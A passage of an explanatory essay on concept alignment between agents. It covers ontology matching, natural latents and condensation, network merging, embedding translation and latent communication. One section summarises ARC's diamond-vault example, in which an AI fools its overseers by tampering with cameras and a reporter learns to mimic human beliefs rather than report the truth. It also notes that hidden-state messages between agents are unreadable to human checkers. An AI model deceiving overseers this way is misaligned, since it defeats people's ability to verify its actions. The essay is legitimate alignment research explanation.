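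Ana could teach Ben her concept of a flood this way by naming dates. She first names a night with a flood and a night without. Ben's records show water on the road and a closed bridge on the flood night and nothing on the other, so both properties get a point. For her second pair of nights, his records show water on the road only on the flood night and roadworks on both. "Water on the road" now has two points, "bridge closed" has one and "roadworks" has minus one. Ben adds up the points for each night in his log and reports the nights with a positive total.

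Kondylidis and colleagues ran 126 such experiments with the conference ontologies, and 226 more after identifying more things that the ontologies had in common. The Student reached more than 80% precision and about 90% recall after a handful of examples. A Student that used strict logic instead of points kept only the properties that followed from every example. Its recall fell as it saw more examples, probably because the databases were incomplete and a single missing record could eliminate the right property.

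These results apply to concepts that both sides already have, because Kondylidis and colleagues built every experiment from a known correspondence between two classes. If Ana's example is a night when the river covered an empty meadow, Ben's records may show nothing unusual. In the experiments, the Student could report that such an example was unclear, and the Teacher would then stop using it. If Ana and Ben did the same, Ben would end up with a concept that fits most of Ana's floods but leaves out those that covered only empty meadows.

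An approximate match may be good enough. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (2025) requires only that the agents' interpretations be similar enough for the task they share. It cites experiments in which robots invented a common vocabulary and communicated successfully, although they never gave the words exactly the same meanings. Ben can ignore wet meadows when the task is closing roads. If the agents later have to estimate how often the river overflows, the difference in meaning will matter, and they won't have learned about it from their earlier success.

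### Keeping an alignment up to date

Once Ana and Ben have an alignment, they can use it to merge their ontologies or to translate between them. If they merge, Ana might need Ben's consent to split "flood" into two kinds. If she splits it without his consent, the merged ontology is out of date and, as Bailin and Truszkowski warn, mismatches can return.

With a mapping, Ana can change her ontology, but somebody has to check the alignment each time she does. The Information Exchange Standard changed custodians in March 2025, and its old and new versions have different numbers of classes, so Rovai limits his results to one file. The work also grows quickly with the number of agents. Seven ontologies need 21 alignments if each pair has its own, as on the conference track, but only seven if each is linked to one common ontology. Rovai found with the building ontologies that each new alignment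 also means checking the whole set again.

Two agents whose concepts are still changing are probably better off keeping a mapping of only the terms they exchange. Merging their two models makes more sense when the concepts have settled, or when the agents constantly need answers that draw on both.

### When there is no single right match

Sometimes people disagree about which terms correspond. One version of OAEI's conference reference alignment records the share of a group of people who agreed with each correspondence, and for some that share was close to zero. When the organisers dropped every correspondence that fewer than half the group accepted, ALIN's recall rose from 0.70 to 0.81, so many of its apparent misses were matches that most of the group rejected. The group judged only correspondences already in the reference, so this exercise couldn't reveal missing ones. Qiang and colleagues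 say that some reference alignments do lack correct matches, and a system that finds one of these loses precision.

A term may also have several partners. Cardiff's single term for passing the year covers two of Liverpool's, and a program that allows only one partner per term has to drop one of the two. Qiang and colleagues report that Agent-OM can propose several partners, but that it is hard to decide how similar a term must be to count as one. When two terms have a very high similarity score, the program also can't determine whether they are equivalent or one is narrower.

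Terms that only partly overlap are even harder to match, and they can be very common. OAEI's 2025 campaign added a track on these relations, with test cases from the catalogues that companies use to classify products. For one pair of catalogues, the reference alignment has 329 matches between equal classes and 55,573 between classes that only overlap. The best system's average F-measure across the five pairs of product catalogues was about 0.09, or about 0.13 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers.

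Finally, a term may have no single counterpart, though an agent can sometimes build one from several of its own terms. For example, one conference ontology has a class of accepted papers, and another can express it only as papers whose decision is an acceptance. Matcha was the only program to look for such combinations in the 2025 main test on conference ontologies, and none of those it proposed was correct. Ben may have nothing to combine for Ana's "soil moisture", since he has no records of rain or of the ground upstream. A matching program should then return no match, and Ben will have to learn the concept if he wants to use Ana's soil moisture forecasts.

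## When can one agent's concepts be expressed in another's?

Matching software needs two finished ontologies to compare. Ana might want to know, before she has seen any of Ben's terms, whether he must be able to express her concepts. Knowing that their forecasts agree would not be enough, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with quite different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this point, and Wentworth and Lorell start from it to look for latent variables that can still be translated between such models.

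Suppose the river has one gauge upstream of the town and one downstream, and each reports a height of 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres. Each gauge reads 1 or 2 on an ordinary night and 3 or 4 on a flood night, and local waves independently determine which of the two heights each gauge reads. Ana explains the readings with a two-valued latent variable, flood or no flood. Ben uses a four-valued latent variable he calls "surge". In his model, the upstream reading always equals the surge, and the downstream reading is 3 or 4 whenever the surge is 3 or 4. Both models give the same probability to every pair of readings.

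Ben can express Ana's concept in his own terms, because a surge of 3 or 4 means a flood and a surge of 1 or 2 means none. Her latent is a function of his, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers. His is not a function of hers, because the surge could be either 3 or 4 when there is a flood. Ana would like a guarantee that her latent will be a function of Ben's, whichever latent he uses.

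### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell put two restrictions on Ben. His model must give the observables the same joint distribution as Ana's, and his latent must account for all the dependence between the observables, so that they are independent once we know the latent's value. They call the second condition mediation. Flood and surge both mediate between the gauges, and the unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls.

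A variable is redundant across a set of observables if each observable alone is enough to determine it. Flood is redundant because you can determine it from either gauge, but surge isn't, because you can't tell a surge of 3 from a surge of 4 using the downstream gauge. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which is redundant to the extent that any small patch of the picture shows it.

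A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant, like flood here. Another example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in its container. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no information about a chunk some distance away.

The main theorem is that *a variable that mediates between two observables determines every variable redundant across them*. To prove this for variables with finitely many values, let M mediate between X and Y, and let R be redundant, so that one rule, *f*, computes R from X and another, *g*, computes it from Y.

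1. Take any value that M can have. Given that value, X and Y are independent, so *f*(X) and *g*(Y) are independent too.
2. Let *p* be the probability, given that value of M, that R equals some particular *r*. Then *f*(X) equals *r* with probability *p*, and so does *g*(Y). By independence, both equal *r* with probability *p*².
3. But *f*(X) and *g*(Y) are always the same, so both equal *r* whenever one does, which has probability *p*.
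4. So *p*² = *p*, and *p* must be 0 or 1. Once we know M, each value of R is either certain or impossible, which means that M determines R.

In the gauge example, if some value of Ben's latent left the chance of a flood at 50%, the gauges would be independent given that value, so half the time one would indicate a flood and the other wouldn't. That never happens, so Ben's latent can't have such a value.

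If Ana's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Ben uses will determine it. If Ben's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different labels.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Ben can use the upstream reading itself as his latent, which is what "surge" amounts to. An observable mediates between itself and anything else, because once we know it there is nothing left about it to predict. For the guarantee to hold, Ana's latent must therefore be a function of the upstream reading. Ben could also have chosen the downstream reading, so her latent must be a function of that too, as redundancy requires.

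This converse depends on letting Ben treat one gauge's raw reading as the hidden cause of everything on the river, which few engineers would do. If Ana knows more about Ben, for instance that he prefers latents with as few values as possible, a weaker condition may be enough. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their condition is the most general one when there are no further constraints on Ben.

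### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real gauges sometimes disagree, so an exact theorem would be of little use. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors and measure them in bits. They measure uncertainty by conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about one variable that remains after we learn another, which is zero when the first is a function of the second. Suppose each observable leaves at most *r* bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable. Suppose also that the joint distribution is within *m* bits of one in which mediation holds exactly, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Then the mediator leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

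One worked example uses a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Ben's latent is the coin's bias, and Ana's is the side that won the first batch. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The winning side is only roughly redundant, because the first batch reveals it but the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in serious doubt only when the bias is that close to one half. Such coins make up about 6% of the range and leave about one bit of doubt each, which is consistent with the 0.058-bit average.

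With *m* = 0 and *r* = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that Ben's latent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Ana's. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. Someone who knew the bias and guessed the winner of the first batch would be wrong about once in eighty tries.

The guarantee's error bound gets worse as the number of observables rises, so Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate observable.

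A latent can also satisfy a guarantee in bits and still fail completely on rare events. If a dam upstream fails on one night in 1,000, the entropy of "the dam has failed" is only about 0.011 bits. Ben's latent could contain no information about dam failures and still satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. For a concept like that, Ana needs an error far smaller than the concept's entropy, or a separate check on the rare cases.

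### What the agents must already share

Two observables have an exact natural latent only if some fact can be determined with certainty from either one, and the observables are independent once we know that fact. Many pairs have no such fact. In Ana's model of rain and floods, all four combinations of rain or no rain with flood or no flood have some probability. A fact determined by rain alone can't depend on whether there is a flood, and a fact determined by floods alone can't depend on whether it rained. A fact that could be determined from either would therefore be the same every night, so it couldn't explain why rain and floods tend to go together. Ana could use floods as her latent and Ben could use rain, and neither latent would determine the other. There isn't a good approximate natural latent either. Whether there is a flood has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and 0.51 bits remain after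 learning whether it rained.

Natural latents are more likely where one cause leaves many clear traces, as temperature does throughout a gas. Wentworth and Lorell also expect them in systems where one part of the state hardly changes and the rest soon becomes nearly independent of its past. The slow part can then be inferred from either the current state or a much later one, and it accounts for almost all the correlation between the two.

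The agents must also agree on what the observables are and how to divide them. Ana and Ben could instead divide the same gauge records into one observable for whether the gauges are in their high range and another for whether each gauge shows the upper or lower reading within its range. These observables are independent because the second depends only on the local waves, so there is no dependence for a latent to explain. Flood is also no longer redundant, because the second observable carries no information about it. So flood was a natural latent only relative to the first division. Wentworth and Lorell usually treat the observables as separated in space or time, which is a sensible default, but their theorem doesn't justify that choice over others.

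This requirement is demanding because Ana and Ben have different observables. They can't use the theorem until they have found at least two things about which their models make the same predictions.

### A translation that nobody has found

Even if Ana's latent is a function of Ben's, someone has to work out which function. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this problem ontology identification in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

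Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond by operating the equipment in a vault. For each possible sequence of actions, it predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks good. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

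The owner's model has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's model might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. There is a simple translation from the AI's model to the owner's. We find the points the diamond occupies and check which of the owner's categories they fall under.

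Christiano and colleagues show why the obvious way to obtain this translation, training a "reporter" on cases where people know the right answer, could fail. The reporter is an added part of the network that answers questions. One possible reporter, the direct translator, applies the function just described. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the video correctly, so they do equally well in training. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and nobody can supply correct training answers for those cases. If a few of the training answers are wrong, the human simulator will do better in training, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

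Ana could have this problem with Ben. Suppose she trains him to answer questions about floods, using nights when her river gauge was working. He could learn to report either the state of the river or what her gauge would lead her to believe about it. She wouldn't notice the difference until silt blocked the gauge.

Using only natural latents doesn't always get Ana or the diamond's owner round the problem. If the diamond's location were a natural latent across two camera views, either view would reveal it and the owner wouldn't need to ask the AI. But when a plan can fool every camera, the location is not redundant across the views, so the guarantee no longer applies. Adding other kinds of sensor might restore the redundancy for a while. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that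 fool them all.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a later approach, which locates a structure inside a model by searching for the reason certain parts of the model's output are correlated. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. If two distant sensors on the grid tend to respond one after the other, the reason may be that gliders are passing both. This is similar to looking for a mediator, and ARC expects the same ideas to apply to messier AI systems.

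Other researchers look for conditions under which the data determine a single set of concepts. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that data from sufficiently diverse classes can identify hidden concepts, without assuming what type they are or what equations connect them to the data. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, the guarantee still covers those. Two agents that met these conditions with the same classes would have good reason to expect to learn the same concepts, but they would still have to agree on the classes.

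### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model contains many, some about the whole region and others about one bend in the river. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of latents. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it by imagining an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook with a tag matching any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Information that bears on two questions should therefore go into one notebook with both tags, because the clerk would have to fetch two copies for a visitor who asks both questions if it were in separate notebooks.

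In the version for probabilities, the questions become given variables and the notebooks become latents. Each latent is tagged with the set of given variables it helps to describe, and the latents tagged with a given variable must together suffice to reconstruct it. For any set of given variables, the entropies of the latents fetched are added up, counting for each latent only the information that the more widely tagged ones don't already supply. This total is never lower than the joint entropy of the given variables in the set. If the two are equal for every set, the condensation is perfect.

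Suppose there are two rivers with two gauges each. Three yes-or-no facts affect each reading: whether it rained in the region, whether that river's sluice is open, and whether there are waves at that gauge. The facts are independent and each has probability one half, so each is worth one bit. A reading is precise enough to reveal all three. The sorted scheme in the table has one notebook for rain, tagged with all four gauges; one for each sluice, tagged with that river's two gauges; and one for the waves at each gauge.

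| Question about | Everything in one notebook | One notebook per gauge | Sorted notebooks | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 7 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Both gauges on one river | 7 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| One gauge on each river | 7 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| All four gauges | 7 bits | 12 bits | 7 bits | 7 bits |

The single notebook is perfectly compressed, but the clerk has to fetch all of it to answer any question. With the sorted notebooks, a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question. Demski (2026) calls this advantage local relevance in *Condensation and relevance*.

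The four gauges have no natural latent between them. Rain alone doesn't mediate, because the two gauges on each river still vary together with that river's sluice. Adding the sluices to the latent would fix this but break redundancy, since a gauge on one river carries no information about the other river's sluice. Condensation handles this case by keeping the three kinds of fact separate.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem concerns two agents, Ana and Ben, who have each condensed the same given variables well. In the perfect case, for any set of those variables, Ana's latents whose tags include the whole set together determine Ben's corresponding latents, and his together determine hers.

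The more widely tagged latents are necessary for this. In her notebook for the first river, Ana records whether the sluice is open. Ben might instead record whether the sluice "matches" the weather, meaning it is open in rain or shut when dry. His scheme takes no more space than hers. Ana can't learn anything about whether the sluice is open from his entry alone, but she can work it out exactly if she also has the rain notebook. Even ideal agents may therefore need to translate their general concepts before they can translate their specific ones.

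A version of the theorem for imperfect condensations limits, in bits, the uncertainty that remains. In an imperfect condensation, information may have leaked into latents with slightly different tags, so Ana may need a few of Ben's neighbouring notebooks to recover one of hers. The latents match one-to-one if three conditions hold for both agents: any large enough part of a latent's given variables nearly determines it, little dependence between latents is left unexplained, and different latents have clearly different sets of tags. If only Ana's latents meet the last condition, each of them matches a group of Ben's. If neither agent's do, it follows only that a few of one agent's latents determine each of the other's.

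A random walk shows how agents can end up with this last kind of match. Suppose the river rises or falls by one centimetre every hour for 1,000 hours, with equal probability. Ana first notes the level at hour 500. Given that level, what happened before is independent of what happened after. She then splits the two halves by noting the levels at hours 250 and 750, and so on. Ben does the same but makes his first cut at hour 450. Both sets of latents are reasonable. Ben's level at hour 450 is a poor estimate of Ana's at hour 500, because the river will typically have moved about 7 centimetres in between. But if his later cuts include hours 490 and 510, the average of those two levels will typically be within about 2 centimetres of hers. A few of Ben's latents together therefore nearly determine Ana's, although no single one corresponds to it. The alignments that matching software produces are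 lists of paired terms, so they could not express this relation.

### How condensation compares with natural latents

A natural latent gives a simple condensation, in which one notebook tagged with everything holds the latent and each observable's remaining details go in a notebook of their own. Conversely, if we take a good condensation and combine all the latents that bear on more than one observable, the combined latent mediates between the observables. In general, though, we can recover it only from all but one of the observables together, not from each one separately. It is a natural latent in the full sense if the observables share almost nothing beyond what the most widely tagged latent contains.

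Condensation covers more cases than natural latents do, but it requires more of Ben's model. If Ana has a natural latent, Ben only needs some latent that mediates, even if the rest of his model is badly organised. Condensation's objectivity theorem requires both agents to have organised their information well.

Some sets of variables have no good condensation. Suppose the two sensors in the earlier alarm example are each wet half the time, independently of each other, and the alarm sounds when exactly one is wet. Any two of these three variables determine the third, so together they contain two bits. But any two of them are also independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks take three bits in total, one more than the variables contain, while putting everything in one notebook means reading too much to answer a question about a single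 variable.

Demski raises further doubts about condensation as a model of thought. It accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. The rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is also hard to justify except by its results. If visitors asked only one question at a time and storage space didn't matter, the best scheme would be a separate compressed answer to each question, with no shared concepts. The theory therefore supports shared concepts for agents who must answer many combinations of questions, which describes Ana and Ben fairly well.

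Both theories assume that the agents already share some variables. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoids calling these observables, because dividing experience into variables already puts a conceptual frame on it. The shared variables can be concepts the agents came to believe in earlier. So the theorems are better suited to extending a shared vocabulary than to starting one.

### Do different agents arrive at the same concepts?

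Wentworth and Lorell think that agents' concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all the meanings that fit. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and separately trained networks appear to have similar internals. Natural latents could help explain this convergence. A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator, so an agent with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It also contains all the information that is redundant across the observables, so it suits an agent that must cope when one source of information fails.

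AI systems may instead have similar concepts because they are trained largely on photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. A vision model and a language model may both learn the concept of a car because people photograph cars and write about them. The networks also share a tendency to learn simple patterns. Both facts would make their concepts similar even if other concepts would work just as well.

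Training on a much wider range of data wouldn't fully answer this objection, because people also design the satellites, scanners and microscopes that collect the data, and decide where to point them. The gas example doesn't fully answer it either, even though temperature seems not to depend on anyone's choice of concepts. Temperature is a natural latent between chunks of gas that are large, well separated and settled. An agent that tracked individual molecules between collisions would divide the gas into different observables, and temperature would explain little of what it saw.

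The objection weakens the evidence that agents with very different data will find the same natural latents, though not the theorems, which concern agents whose observables already agree. Nearly all the agents compared so far have learned from human experience or from records of it. Even babies share their senses and surroundings with the adults who teach them. Stronger evidence would come from systems whose concepts could be translated even though they learned from data with little human selection, at scales of size or time that people don't normally deal with.

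For many purposes, Ana doesn't need to know why Ben's concepts resemble hers. If he learned from cameras that engineers aimed at roads and bridges, he will probably have concepts for the things engineers care about. But a resemblance that comes from the data may not last once he starts learning from something else, such as raw radar returns from the whole valley. Ana should then check her translations again, even if they have worked for years.

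## Can two neural networks be combined into one shared model?

If Ana and Ben are both neural networks, there may be no written list of their concepts to give to matching software. But a network's weights and its internal activity on any input are all numbers. Researchers have tried to combine the weights, to translate between the internal activity of different networks, and to make networks learn a common code. For each attempt, the test of acceptance is whether Ana's part still predicts what it predicted before.

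### Why averaging weights usually fails

Suppose Ana and Ben have each learned to work out how far the river level has moved since yesterday, whether up or down. Each network has two hidden units between its input and its output. A hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Ana's first unit has weight 1, so it responds to rises, and her second has weight −1, so it responds to falls. Her output is the sum of the two. Ben's network is the same except that his first unit responds to falls and his second to rises. Both networks are always right. But if we average their weights, both hidden units get a weight of 0, so the averaged network always reports no movement.

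Reordering a network's hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, never changes what the network computes. If we swap Ben's two units, his weights match Ana's exactly, so averaging the two networks leaves them unchanged. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, so two networks trained from different random weights will almost never end up with the same one.

Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. A network's loss is its average error on some data. To find the barrier between two networks, researchers average the networks' weights in different proportions and compare each resulting network's loss with the average of the two original losses in the same proportions. The barrier is the largest increase. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the units would remove the barrier between most separately trained networks. Ainsworth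 and colleagues supported this with Git Re-Basin, a family of methods. One of these, weight matching, looks for the order of units that makes the two networks' weights most similar. According to *BUMP* (2026), their demonstration covered only networks with one type of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width.

Weight matching helps less at ordinary widths. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) merged pairs of image classifiers that were trained on the same photos and were each right 86.7% of the time. Simply averaging their weights produced models that were right 60.9% of the time, and matching the weights before averaging raised this to 80.4%.

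Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need more than reordering because some of their internal activity can also be rotated without changing the output, if the weights are rotated to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used training data to find the best rotation as well as the best order. For two small GPT-2-style language models, the barrier was 4.35 with plain averaging, 1.57 with weight matching and 0.41 with the paper's method. A barrier of 4.35 means that the worst average typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) about 1/77 of the probability the parents give it. At 0.41, the probability is about a third lower than the parents'. For two image transformers, the barrier fell to zero. The method also found a path with no barrier between image transformers of different widths, but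 only by weighting the average towards the larger one.

Merging is much easier when both networks began as copies of one partly trained network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports a 2020 finding that such networks can have almost no barrier between them, even if their later training differs in its random details. This is probably because the role of each hidden unit is largely fixed before the copies separate. Task arithmetic, introduced in 2022, relies on this shared starting point. It subtracts the original network's weights from those of each fine-tuned copy, then adds all the differences to the original. These differences can still conflict. Ito and colleagues describe a 2023 method, TIES-Merging, that drops small changes and chooses one direction when the copies change a weight in opposite directions. Ana and Ben could use these methods only if their networks started as copies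 of the same network.

Even a barrier of zero doesn't show that a merged network passes the acceptance test, because the barrier is calculated from average error. Two classifiers that each classify 92% of photos correctly may make mistakes on different photos, so they could disagree on up to 16% of them, and no single network can match both classifiers on those photos.

### Merging networks that learned different things

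Ana and Ben have different data, which makes merging harder. Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game*, trained two networks to write captions for photos, each with its own set of object types. The two networks scored 0.335 and 0.326, on a scale from 0 to 1, for naming the right objects across all the types. A network made by averaging their weights scored 0.010.

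Weight matching is little help here, since it looks for units that do the same job. Ito and colleagues trained one classifier on aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and another on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. After weight matching, the merged network did worse than a plain average. Their own method instead looks for an order in which the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible. It then adds the weights instead of averaging them. If W stands for a layer's weights and *a* for the activity that reaches it, the merged layer computes

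(W_Ana + W_Ben)(a_Ana + a_Ben) = W_Ana a_Ana + W_Ben a_Ben + W_Ana a_Ben + W_Ben a_Ana

The first two terms are what each network would have computed alone, and the last two are interference. If the interference were zero and the hidden units' responses were also additive, the merged network's output scores would be the sum of the original networks' scores. This is easier to achieve in wide networks because they have more room to keep the two computations separate.

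The merged classifier had five outputs, so its first output stood for both "aeroplane" and "dog". On photos from all ten classes, it was right 83.25% of the time, compared with 79.51% for running both parents and averaging their scores, and 65.31% for MuDSC-Align, an earlier merging method. The 65.31% is not far above what one parent could score without any merging, which would be about 58% if it was right on about 95% of photos from its own classes and guessed a fifth of the others correctly.

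Ito and colleagues measured accuracy on all the photos together, not separately on each parent's half, and they leave better preservation of each parent's performance to future work. The combined model has probably lost some of that performance. A similar classifier trained on all ten classes is right 92% of the time, although telling ten classes apart is harder than telling five apart.

These networks turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so adding two sets of scores multiplies the probabilities. If Ana gives a flood 90% and Ben gives it 80%, the merged network gives 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 97%, which matches neither forecast. The 97% is correct if both started at 50% and had independent evidence. If both relied on the same rainfall report, the merged network counts it twice.

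### Translating between representations

Ana and Ben can avoid this damage by leaving both networks unchanged and translating between their internal states. This is fairly easy if someone has both networks' responses to the same inputs. One method trains a small extra layer, called a stitching layer, to convert the activity halfway through one network into activity that the second half of the other can use.

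Another method, called relative representations, describes each item by its similarity to a set of reference items, or anchors. Moschella and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) explains it. Ana and Ben first agree on some anchors, such as ten memorable nights. Each then describes any other night by ten numbers, its similarity to each anchor in their own network. Ana's internal coordinates may look nothing like Ben's, but if the same nights are similar in both networks, the two lists will nearly match.

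Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator, vec2vec, that needs no shared examples. It learned from two sets of text embeddings, each produced by a different model from a million passages that the other model never received. One adapter per model converts its embeddings into a common space, and another converts them back. Training pushes the translator towards four goals:

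- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
- So should one that goes to the other model's space and back.
- Texts that were similar before translation should be equally similar after it.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues checked how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding than to any of the thousands of others. The table gives this share for four of the twenty model pairs. They trained the translator on web questions and Wikipedia answers, so the medical records are the hardest test.

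| From → to | Web questions, no translation | Web questions | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTE → GTR | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Stella → GTE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Stella and GTE are both based on an older model called BERT, and their embeddings already match without a translator, so the results between unrelated models are more impressive. But translation between unrelated models can fail on unfamiliar text, and the failure doesn't show up in cosine similarity, the usual measure. When medical records were translated from GTR to E5, their average cosine similarity to the correct embeddings was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, yet the translator picked out the right record only 1% of the time. It had probably learned what medical records have in common but lost what distinguishes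 one from another. If Ana sent Ben her state on a flood night this way, he might learn that the night was wet but not how it differed from other wet nights.

Dar's mini-vec2vec is much simpler than vec2vec. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters across the two models by comparing how similar each model's clusters are to one another. It uses these matches to fit a linear map that is close to a rotation, then refines the map by repeatedly translating embeddings and matching them to their nearest neighbours. Dar reports that it performs as well as or better than vec2vec with 60,000 examples instead of two million, and that it runs on an ordinary processor.

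### Do networks converge on one representation?

Both translators depend on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, well-trained networks converge on the same geometry, meaning that they represent the same things as similar, whatever their design or starting weights. Jha and colleagues go further and propose that networks trained on the same type of data with the same objective become so similar that a program can learn to translate between them without paired examples.

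The translators' success on web questions is good evidence for this. A nearly rigid rotation is enough, which is striking because a rotation preserves all distances. The results on medical records are evidence against it, at least for data unlike the translator's training data. The models learned from human-written text, so the earlier objection about shared training data applies to these results too.

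The hypothesis would also be less useful to Ana and Ben than it sounds, because two networks can represent the same nights as similar and still output different probabilities of a flood.

### Passing hidden states between language models

Language models that work together usually send each other text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods that send internal states instead. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while a single hidden state takes more than 40,000 bits to store, although much of its content may be useless to the receiver.

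Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, tested such a method, Interlat, on simulated household tasks. One model made a plan, and a second received the hidden states that produced the plan's words, through an adapter much like a stitching layer. On familiar kinds of tasks, the receiver completed 70.5% with hidden states and 64.3% with the plan as text, but it had been trained on hidden states. A receiver trained to read written plans completed 67.1%. On unfamiliar tasks, the two receivers were almost equal, at 65.4% for hidden states and 64.9% for text. On a set of mathematics problems, written plans did slightly better overall.

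The method also worked between model families. A LLaMA model that learned to use hidden states from a Qwen model did about as well as one that received them from another LLaMA model. In each case the receiver had to retrain, so its earlier predictions may have changed. People also can't read the messages, which are lists of numbers. Liu considers this a serious drawback wherever someone has to check what the agents are doing, for example when an engineer needs to work out from Ana's message why Ben closed the bridge.

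### Learning a shared code

Agents can also develop common labels while they are still learning. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, describe a game in which two agents look at the same object from different viewpoints. Each forms an internal state *z* from what it sees, and neither can inspect the other's. They play as follows:

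1. The speaker draws a label at random, using the probabilities that its own model gives each label in light of its internal state.
2. The listener compares the proposed label with its current one and accepts the proposal with probability

   r = min(1, P(z_listener | proposed label) / P(z_listener | current label)).

3. After going through all the objects, the listener updates its model to fit the labels it now has. The agents then swap roles.

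A listener therefore always accepts a label that explains its own state better than its current label does, and sometimes accepts one that explains it less well. No one tells either agent whether a label is correct.

Suppose two labels, "ka" and "bo", start out equally likely. Ana's state is four times as likely under "ka" as under "bo", so she proposes "ka" 80% of the time. Ben's state is twice as likely under "bo". Someone who could see both states would combine the 4 to 1 evidence for "ka" with the 2 to 1 evidence for "bo" and conclude that "ka" is twice as likely. The game reaches the same odds. If Ben's current label is "bo", Ana proposes "ka" with probability 0.8 and he accepts with probability 1/2, so he switches with probability 0.4. If his label is "ka", she proposes "bo" with probability 0.2 and he always accepts, so he switches with probability 0.2. Since he leaves "bo" at twice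 the rate he leaves "ka", he has "ka" two-thirds of the time in the long run.

This works in general because the rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate. The target here is the joint posterior, the probability of each label given both agents' states:

P(label | z_Ana, z_Ben) ∝ P(label) × P(z_Ana | label) × P(z_Ben | label)

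The chance of accepting a proposed label depends on how much more probable it is than the current label under the target distribution, corrected for how often the speaker proposes each label. When Ana speaks, she proposes labels in proportion to P(label) × P(z_Ana | label). The correction cancels those two factors and leaves only P(z_Ben | label), which Ben can calculate alone. This method counts the prior, P(label), once, whereas adding the two networks' scores counts it twice.

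The target distribution treats the agents' states as independent given the label, so any dependence between them has to come through the label. If Ana and Ben both watch through the same dirty camera, this assumption fails and they count the camera's errors twice. They must also know that they are looking at the same object. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the game to larger groups, for which it samples the joint posterior approximately. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats it as an open question whether human conversation does anything similar.

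### Collective world models

A label for a still picture doesn't predict what will happen next. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025) gave each of two agents a model of how its surroundings change and a channel for messages. Together the agents had to move a point around a star-shaped curve. One saw the point's horizontal position clearly and its vertical position only roughly, and the other saw the reverse. Each controlled movement along one diagonal, so each agent's movements changed both coordinates.

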